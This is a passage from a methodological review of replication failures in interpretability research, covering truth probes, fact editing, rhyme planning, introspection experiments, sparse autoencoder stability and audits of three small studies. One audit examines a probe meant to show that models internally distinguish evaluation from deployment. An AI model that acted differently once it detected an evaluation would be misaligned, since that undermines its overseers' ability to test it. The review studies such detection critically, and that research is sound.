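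In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe that only checked whether the label repeated the word in Alice's sentence would give the same results, so the probes may have detected that repetition rather than her opinion.

In another prompt, Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. With this prompt, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies. Two simpler methods mostly kept giving the right one, so the problem doesn't appear every time.

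Collin Burns, who commented on drafts of the critique, had argued in a 2022 essay that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text. The banana experiment doesn't settle the question, because researchers could easily tell a feature for the word "Banana" from one for a belief.

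The original study already contained a warning in its results for a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This method ignores the rule that probabilities should add up to 1, yet Scott Emmons noticed in 2023 that it was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. The rule therefore seems to have contributed very little, although it was the reason for thinking that the probe had found knowledge. The other obvious control would have been to plant an irrelevant word, which needs no new data and works for any method that finds a direction without labels.

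### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and co-authors introduced in 2022, is a method for finding where a model stores a fact. The researcher adds noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activation at one layer and position at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Averaged over 1,000 statements, the strongest effects in GPT-2 XL included those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and his co-authors then changed facts in the model by editing weights in that region, which seemed to confirm the location.

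*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict where editing works. This finding contradicts the conclusion people drew from the tracing measurements, not the measurements themselves.

A successful edit at the traced location is weak evidence because it doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the same edit would fail elsewhere, or that no other location would work better. Editing layers that tracing did not select would have tested all three claims. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* cites 14 studies that used edits or steering at a suggested location to support their conclusions, so omitting this control was common in the field.

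Later studies have found similar gaps. Gupta and Shenk's two rankings of attention heads, for instance, had almost nothing in common, but they compared reading information with intervening on it. Causal tracing and editing are both interventions, so their disagreement is more surprising. Knowing that one kind of change at a layer affects the output apparently does little to help predict what another kind will do there.

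### Competing mechanisms

Meng and his co-authors also released a collection of factual prompts, which Francesco Ortu and co-authors built on in 2024. They gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete this with "Apple", which it has learned, or copy "Google" from the previous sentence. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B on about 10,000 prompts each and concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which word the model produces, mostly by promoting or suppressing the copied word.

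Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms*", repeated the study in all three ways and kept them apart.

They first reran the analysis on the original models. The paper had stated that each model completed its prompts correctly when the "Redefine" sentence was missing, but this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia and only 5,179 of those for GPT-2. After they filtered the prompts properly, the main findings still held in both models. However, in Pythia, neither the new results nor the original ones supported the paper's smaller claim that factual information sits at the position of the subject.

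When they then changed the second sentence to a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", the score for the copied word dropped markedly. Much of the original effect may therefore come from repeating a sentence almost word for word. More than half the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and changing the attention of the selected heads was ineffective on topics that were rare in the dataset. In some categories the subject contained the answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains the name of its maker.

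Finally, they tried a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found much less specialization. One head contributed strongly to the copied word, while several heads contributed to the factual word.

Ortu and his co-authors could have caught the filtering error by running each prompt once and counting the correct answers. Keeping one sentence format and a few topics out of the main analysis would have revealed the other problems. The repetition, including failed runs, took just under 100 hours on one GPU.

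### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. They gave it the opening "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the last word of the second line, but only when they did this at the line break. That experiment used one poem. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a word the researchers had picked made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

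Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but have features that can write to several later layers. The method of finding features also changed. Anthropic had worked backwards from a particular completion, but no tools for this existed for the open transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features that promote rhyming words.

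The intervention again had an effect at exactly one position, in each of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. But this position was the last token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it, where the rhyming word was due. The intervention had no effect at the line break. The probability of the new word reached 0.48 and 0.85 in two combinations and stayed below 0.01 in the other five.

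Random features also had most of their influence at the end of the prompt, although their effects were far smaller. A single sharp peak can therefore show where a model's output is most sensitive to intervention without showing where the model computes its choice.

These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran another test in which the models had to write the whole last line, and intervened at the line break before it. In one version with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts. The target rhyme appeared at the end of 38 lines, compared with 21 without the intervention. Excluding lines that ended in "around" itself, the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.42).

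Jacopin also reports stricter recounts, in which the intervention seems to remove the target rhyme. The strictest counts only lines without the word "around". It finds the rhyme in 17 of the 715 unsteered lines that lack the word and in none of the steered ones, but only 17 of the 720 steered lines lack it. At the unsteered rate, we would expect fewer than one rhyme among those 17 lines, so finding none is very weak evidence that the intervention removed it.

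The most convincing test used minimal pairs and no features. Jacopin took two poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme. While Gemma 2 2B processed one poem, he replaced its activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other. The next line rhymed with the other poem in 11 of 1,260 attempts, compared with 4 without the replacement. If the line break had contained the whole plan, about 357 lines should have switched, since the unaltered model rhymed with its own poem that many times.

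The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the last word, but the model didn't seem to use it for the rhyme. Jacopin calculates that the test could have detected switches in as few as 1.4% of lines. This estimate is optimistic because the 1,260 lines came from only seven pairings of poems and so weren't independent.

Jacopin describes the line-break plan as "not recovered" and doesn't claim to have refuted it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than these models, which may explain the different result. The closest thing to a reply comes from Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the original researchers, who reported with Michael Hanna in 2026 that rhyme planning occurs in Qwen3 models and gets stronger as the models get larger.

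The original study would have been easier to judge if it had included random features, used more poems in the position experiment and published the steering strength. Replacing one poem's activations with those from a matched poem would be a good test for Claude too, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Jacopin's repetition also corrected an earlier paper of his own. That paper had reported three rhyme features as active at the end of the prompt, but the correct value for all three was zero. The code had read activations from the wrong place in the network, so rerunning it would have reproduced the error.

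### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added directions for known concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything. They sometimes reported an injected thought and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. The original claim was already modest, since Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

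The main control was to ask the same question without injecting anything. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the production models gave no false alarms in 100 such trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. This result rules out a model that always says yes, but a model that says yes whenever something seems odd could also give no false alarms.

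Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this possibility by manipulating the input text instead of the activations. Models could not reliably distinguish changes to the text from changes to their activations, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models. The same text-only check gave a discouraging result for feature 9,041.

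Experiments on open models have given mixed results. *Introspection or entropy?* reproduced the basic effect, then checked whether injection also makes a model say yes to unrelated factual questions. It concluded that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) ran a similar check on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and got a more favourable result. The model denied the injection in its written answers, but the probability of "yes" rose by up to 39.1 percentage points, depending on the background information in the prompt. For factual questions with a clear answer, that probability moved by less than 0.2 points. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain the difference. However, in several conditions the injection had a larger effect on confusing questions than on questions about introspection, so uncertainty may explain some of the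 difference.

In the same study, random noise of the same length as the concept direction had almost no effect. This is a weak control, as in other steering experiments, because it matches only the length. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* instead matches the impact of the disturbance. It also includes a positive control, a model trained to report steering, which showed that the test can detect this ability when it is present. None of the earlier studies it reviews combined all the controls it describes as necessary.

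In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, Shiller reviewed a year of introspection experiments and reran existing set-ups on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined how the results relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states, and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection.

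Shiller doesn't rule out introspection. The most plausible candidates are proprietary models, and nobody outside the companies can change those models' activations to repeat the original experiment. Open models behave similarly, perhaps for mundane reasons, so Shiller argues that the companies should now show that their models are different. The finding that models sometimes report injections has replicated quite well, but researchers dispute what it means. That question would have come up sooner if the original experiment had included the comparison with manipulated inputs that Singh and colleagues later made.

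### Training the SAE again

Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same texts and model with an SAE retrained from a different random start. Estimates of how many features reappear vary widely. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of features reappeared in a second SAE for Llama 3 8B, while Gerasimov and colleagues found matches for about 75% in GPT-2. The studies used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

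Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in seven of ten models the features most important to the model's predictions were less stable than other features, although one would expect them to be the most stable. They ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions, then looked in other SAEs for a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match. In the five most affected models, between 19 and 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match.

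They trace this to a few enormous values in the activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction and can do so in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0). A single feature pointing along it needs an activation of 1. Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can reconstruct the same vector with activations of about 0.83 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Another training run may produce a different pair. Each feature in the pair also looks very important, because ablating it leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled.

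The single feature has a total activation of 1, and the pair has 1.67. A penalty on total activation should therefore favour the single feature, and every training run should then find it. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty when training five SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The share of top-50 features with a match in another SAE rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

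The penalty seems to have brought the improvement by making the training runs agree on how to divide up the dominant direction, which is not quite what the example suggests. The number of features that point only partly along that direction grew from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But the share of them with a match rose from 3% to 72%.

The 94.9% figure also applies only to the top 50 features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, sharing among the top features rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Across all features, it stayed between 44% and 68%, so a typical feature still has only about an even chance of reappearing.

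The problem was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where 87% of the top features reappeared without any correction. This is only mildly reassuring for feature 9,041, because the researcher picked it for its mean difference between urgent and calm sentences, while the study ranked features by the effect of ablation. The direct check is to train a second SAE and look for a matching feature, which would also have revealed the instability in the older studies.

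### Why these cases give no failure rate

Most of these findings were noticed because something changed when they were repeated. Repetitions that confirm the original are harder to publish and less likely to be discussed, so the proportion of failures in this list can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the field. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida could estimate an error rate for syntax because they drew their 148 contrasts at random from a journal. A similar estimate for interpretability would require a list of findings, a random sample from it and a definition of failure fixed in advance. Even with a sample of 50 findings, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points if the true failure rate were 30%.

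Failure would be hard to define, because counting papers, claims or models would give three different failure rates. Jacopin divides the poetry result into three claims. One held up with qualifications, and the other two were not recovered. Dotsinski and colleagues list four claims, which mostly held in the original models but weakened in a newer one.

Bai and colleagues had AI agents check 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of which AI agents had also produced, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. This is evidence that research code is often in poor condition, not that 90% of findings are false. Many failures were missing software packages or programming errors, and a single failed item in any of three runs was enough to count. In one case, the rerun found largely the same circuit, but a change in a correlation from 0.66 to 0.72 counted as a failure.

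Trott (2025) discusses a further difficulty with new models in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Estimating a failure rate across models requires a population of models to sample from, and nobody has defined one. It also isn't obvious when two models have the "same" mechanism, since two attention heads might do the same job but sit in different layers or appear at different points in training.

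Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads developed at very similar times, after about 1,000 training steps, and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their positions in the network varied considerably more. A claim about when these heads appear would therefore have replicated much better than a claim about which layer they appear in.

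## Auditing three small studies

Since nobody knows how often interpretability findings fail, readers have to judge each study from its methods. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. How many independent units are there?
2. How many features, layers or settings did the researchers compare?
3. Which data chose the result, and which data tested it?
4. Which baseline did the result have to beat?
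5. Which confounds remain open?
6. Does the evidence show that these texts differ, that such texts differ in general, that the difference follows the concept, or that the model uses it?

The last answer matters only in relation to what the authors claim, because a modest claim needs less evidence.

### Paradoxes and contradictions

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for internal traces of inconsistency in Gemma 3 4B. Lee later retitled the paper *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions*, but the figures below come from the first version. The 85 prompts form 17 families, each with a puzzling statement such as "This sentence is false", three rewordings of it, and one coherent statement on the same topic, such as "The previous sentence is false". Six families are contradictions, eight are paradoxes, and three are conceptual questions that Lee calls underdetermined.

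The main result comes from linear probes that separate coherent from puzzling statements at 35 depths (the embeddings and 34 layers). The best probe, at layer 18, had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups.

Lee handled the dependence between prompts well, keeping each family together when splitting the data and shuffling labels only within families for the permutation test. None of the 1,999 shuffles matched the real result, so the p-value was 0.0005, or 0.0175 after a Bonferroni correction for 35 depths. If the predictions were independent, this test would have 80% power for a true balanced accuracy of about 0.75, and it would usually miss a layer with a true balanced accuracy of 0.65. The estimate of 0.79 is also imprecise because it depends on only 17 coherent statements, which alone give it a margin of error of about 0.10.

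As Lee points out, every coherent statement in the study is a control, so coherence is confounded with a prompt's role in the design. Three text-only classifiers scored at most 0.54, but a surface cue may still distinguish puzzling statements from coherent ones. The rewordings include a question wherever possible, while the coherent statements that the paper prints are all declarative. If this holds for all 17 families, a rule that calls every question puzzling and everything else coherent would correctly label 25% of the puzzling statements and all the coherent ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.625, higher than any of the three classifiers' scores.

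The activation probe did even better, so questions can't be the whole explanation. But the near-chance baselines are weaker evidence than they look, and they don't justify Lee's remark that the signal is not a proxy for surface form. The more careful claim in the limitations section is only that the baselines reduce this concern.

Lee also ran an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 and picked two features for each of the four labels, using the same 85 prompts to choose the features and to display them. About 11 features were active per prompt, so at most about 930 could have been active across all the prompts, and the search covered far fewer features than the SAE's total.

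Feature 753 was active on three of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and on no others. All three could be versions of the same paradox, since each paradox has four wordings. Even if the prompts were unrelated, a feature active on three random prompts would have a 5% chance of all three being paradoxes. Among 100 such features, we would expect five to show the same pattern as feature 753.

For the underdetermined label, the sample is too small for any feature to pass a Bonferroni correction. There are 680 ways to choose three families out of 17, so the p-value can't fall below 0.0015, but a correction for 930 features requires it to be below about 0.00005.

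None of this contradicts Lee, who describes the features as "candidates, not semantic identifications" and reports no p-values for them. Lee also warns that several of them closely follow the overall length of the activation. The features show that these prompts differ in this model, which is all Lee claims.

The easiest useful addition would be 12 new families, four of each puzzling kind, with equal numbers of wordings and questions on the coherent and puzzling sides. Lee could then repeat the probe without the imbalance and test the eight candidate features on prompts that weren't used to select them. With four paradox families out of 12, a feature could reach a p-value of 0.002, low enough to remain significant after correction for testing eight features.

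### A probe for being tested

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* has many more test prompts, but they come from only two sources. The probe is a difference-in-means direction computed from 16 pairs of contrasting phrases, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The paper reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models and concludes that all six internally distinguish evaluation from deployment.

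The 16 pairs are separate from the four datasets used later, which is a strength. However, the AUROC uses only two of those datasets. It compares 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with 100 user requests from WildChat, and is averaged over ten such draws. The other two, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, only set the threshold for a separate accuracy figure.

With 100 prompts on each side, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.041. A test at a single layer chosen in advance would therefore have 80% power to detect a true AUROC of about 0.61. Picking the best of 64 independent layers would typically produce an AUROC of about 0.60 from noise in the choice of prompts alone, so that noise doesn't explain values above 0.7. But these calculations apply only to MASK and WildChat. The test has only one benchmark and one collection of ordinary requests to support a claim about evaluations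 in general.

In Nemotron3-49B, the last-token probe worked only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead, the middle and late layers separated the two sources in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The threshold from GSM8K and TruthfulQA gave below-chance accuracy on MASK, and the paper acknowledges that the direction of the separation depends on the benchmark.

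The baseline was a set of random directions, whose AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Their average has to be near 0.5, however different the two sources are, because a random direction is equally likely to point either way and reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The narrow spread across ten seeds is more informative, provided that each seed used a single direction. Directions from the same 16 pairs with randomly swapped sides would be a harder baseline to beat, like the one that cast doubt on Manek's scores.

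Matching the pairs on style, length and topic keeps those properties from shaping the direction, but the test prompts still differ in all three. MASK prompts also assign the model a role and press it to say something false. In one, the model plays a supermarket manager told to blame a closure on the area's safety instead of on money.

The paper's check on its scoring shows how easily role-play can be mistaken for evaluation awareness. Its main judge, a language model with a detailed rubric, found signs of awareness in 3% to 6% of answers from the post-trained Olmo3 models. A second judge with a looser rubric found them in 57% to 67%. The researchers read 80 answers from four models that only the second judge had scored highly, and just four explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the disagreements involved reasoning about the assigned role or instructions, which a probe could also mistake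 for evaluation awareness.

The paper also reports that the probe barely predicts which answers mention being tested, with rank correlations below 0.19. Such mentions were so rare that a high correlation was impossible. If a share *p* of answers gets a positive score and a perfect probe ranks all of them first, the correlation is about

√(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

The correlation can reach at most 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of answers were positive, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where five of 3,000 were. The weak correlation is therefore some evidence of a mismatch in Olmo3-32B but almost none in Nemotron3-49B.

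The steering results give some support to the claim that the direction affects what models write. In three of the four models tested, steering towards the evaluation side raised the judge's score at the best layer by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In the fourth, Qwen3-32B, the effect varied irregularly from layer to layer, and many settings produced empty answers. At full strength, the added vector was as long as an average activation. The paper lists random directions as a control for its classification and correlation results but not for steering, so part of the effect could come from the size of the added vector rather than its direction.

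On this evidence, the six models distinguish MASK prompts from WildChat prompts along a direction built from other texts. Concluding that they distinguish evaluation from deployment would require more evidence. The easiest way to get it would be to fix the layer beforehand and score the saved directions on Devbunova's prompts, which vary purpose and format independently. This would take a few hundred short runs per model and no new probe.

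### The same meaning in different forms

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B on 241 matched sets containing 688 texts on seven topics. Most sets express one idea in three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The author describes the series as a small-scale attempt to replicate earlier work and has moderate confidence in the method.

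For each of the 20 combinations of topic and form, the author looked for "specialist" SAE features. A feature's score is the number of texts in the combination on which its activation reaches 5, minus the number of such texts outside it. The outside count excludes other forms of the same topic, so a feature isn't penalized for responding to all three forms. The specialists had a mean Cohen's *d* of 5.1 in GPT-2 and 7.2 in Gemma.

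Chance selection can't explain these enormous effects, even though the same texts were used to choose the features and to measure them. With about 34 texts in a group and 585 outside it, the largest *d* among 24,576 features of normally distributed noise would be about 0.7.

The problem is that *d* compares a group such as symbolic arithmetic with texts on other topics, including Python code and Spanish greetings, without using the matching. A large *d* shows that a feature distinguishes "8-3" from "Buenos días", which any digit detector could do, but it can't show whether the feature responds to form or meaning.

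An earlier post in the series shows that narrow wording is a bigger danger here than noise. *A black box made less opaque part 1* chose specialists using short lists, with ten sentences each for formal and conversational English. Most of these specialists were barely active on the 688 new texts in *A black box made less opaque part 2*, and the author concluded that they had depended on the wording of the first lists. The new texts were a useful but lenient held-out test, because at least five sentences appear in both collections.

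The first post also reports two errors in its own analysis. The author had included padding tokens in the averages and had averaged activations before passing them to the SAE, which was trained on single-token activations. More specialists appeared after each correction.

The matched sets do contribute to the main finding, that specialists respond to form more than meaning. For each topic, the author compared the top five specialists for each form using Jaccard similarity, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarity averaged 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma, or a little more than one shared feature out of five.

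The post compares these values with 1.0, the score for perfect detectors of meaning. That standard is too high if the lists are unstable. Specialist scores are whole numbers no higher than the number of texts in a group, which means many features may tie or nearly tie for the top five. Two samples of the same form might then share only some of their specialists.

The easiest addition would therefore be to split the texts of each form in half, find the top five specialists in each half, and calculate the same similarity between the halves. This needs no new texts or model runs. The 0.15 similarity between forms is good evidence that specialists depend on form if the halves score 0.8, but almost no evidence if they score 0.2.

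The post also finds that the full set of feature values groups texts by topic, and attributes this to meaning. But matched texts often share most of their words, as in "I think the meeting went pretty well today" and "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today", so word counts would group many of them by topic too.

Ablating specialists sometimes changed the model's next word. The highest rates among the 44 conditions in each model were 58% for German prompts in GPT-2 and 91% for Spanish prompts in Gemma. With 12 prompts per language, these rates correspond to about 7 and 11 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 12 is 32% to 81%.

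The controls were random features and specialists for other topics. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, and only about 1% of GPT-2's features are active on a given text, so most random features would have no effect, regardless of whether ablating the specialists has one. Features equally active on the same prompts would be a fairer control.

The conclusions about model size have the least support. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and SAEs, and 7% to 38% of the features in Gemma's SAE were active on a text. Even a paired comparison of these two models across seven topics would have 80% power only for effect sizes of about 1.3 or larger. Testing the effect of size would require several models from one family, with similarly trained SAEs.

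### The three audits side by side

| | Paradox study | Evaluation-awareness study | GPT-2 and Gemma comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | 17 families | 16 pairs for the direction; two sources for the test | Seven topics, two models |
| Comparisons | 35 depths; up to 930 active features | All layers of six models | 24,576 GPT-2 features in each of four layers, for 20 groups |
| Chosen and tested on | Separate families for the probe; the same prompts for the features | Separate data for the direction; the test prompts for the best layer | The same texts |
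| Main baseline | Labels shuffled within families | Random directions | A perfect score of 1.0 |
| Open confounds | Questions and the role of controls | Role-play, format and length | Shared words, different SAEs |
| Detectable with 80% power | Balanced accuracy of 0.75 | AUROC of 0.61 at one planned layer | Paired effect size of 1.3 across topics |
| Claim supported | Such statements differ in general (probe); these prompts differ (features) | MASK and WildChat prompts differ; steering changes the output in three models | These groups of texts differ |
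| Cheapest addition | 12 balanced new families | Prompts that cross purpose with format | Similarity between halves of one form |
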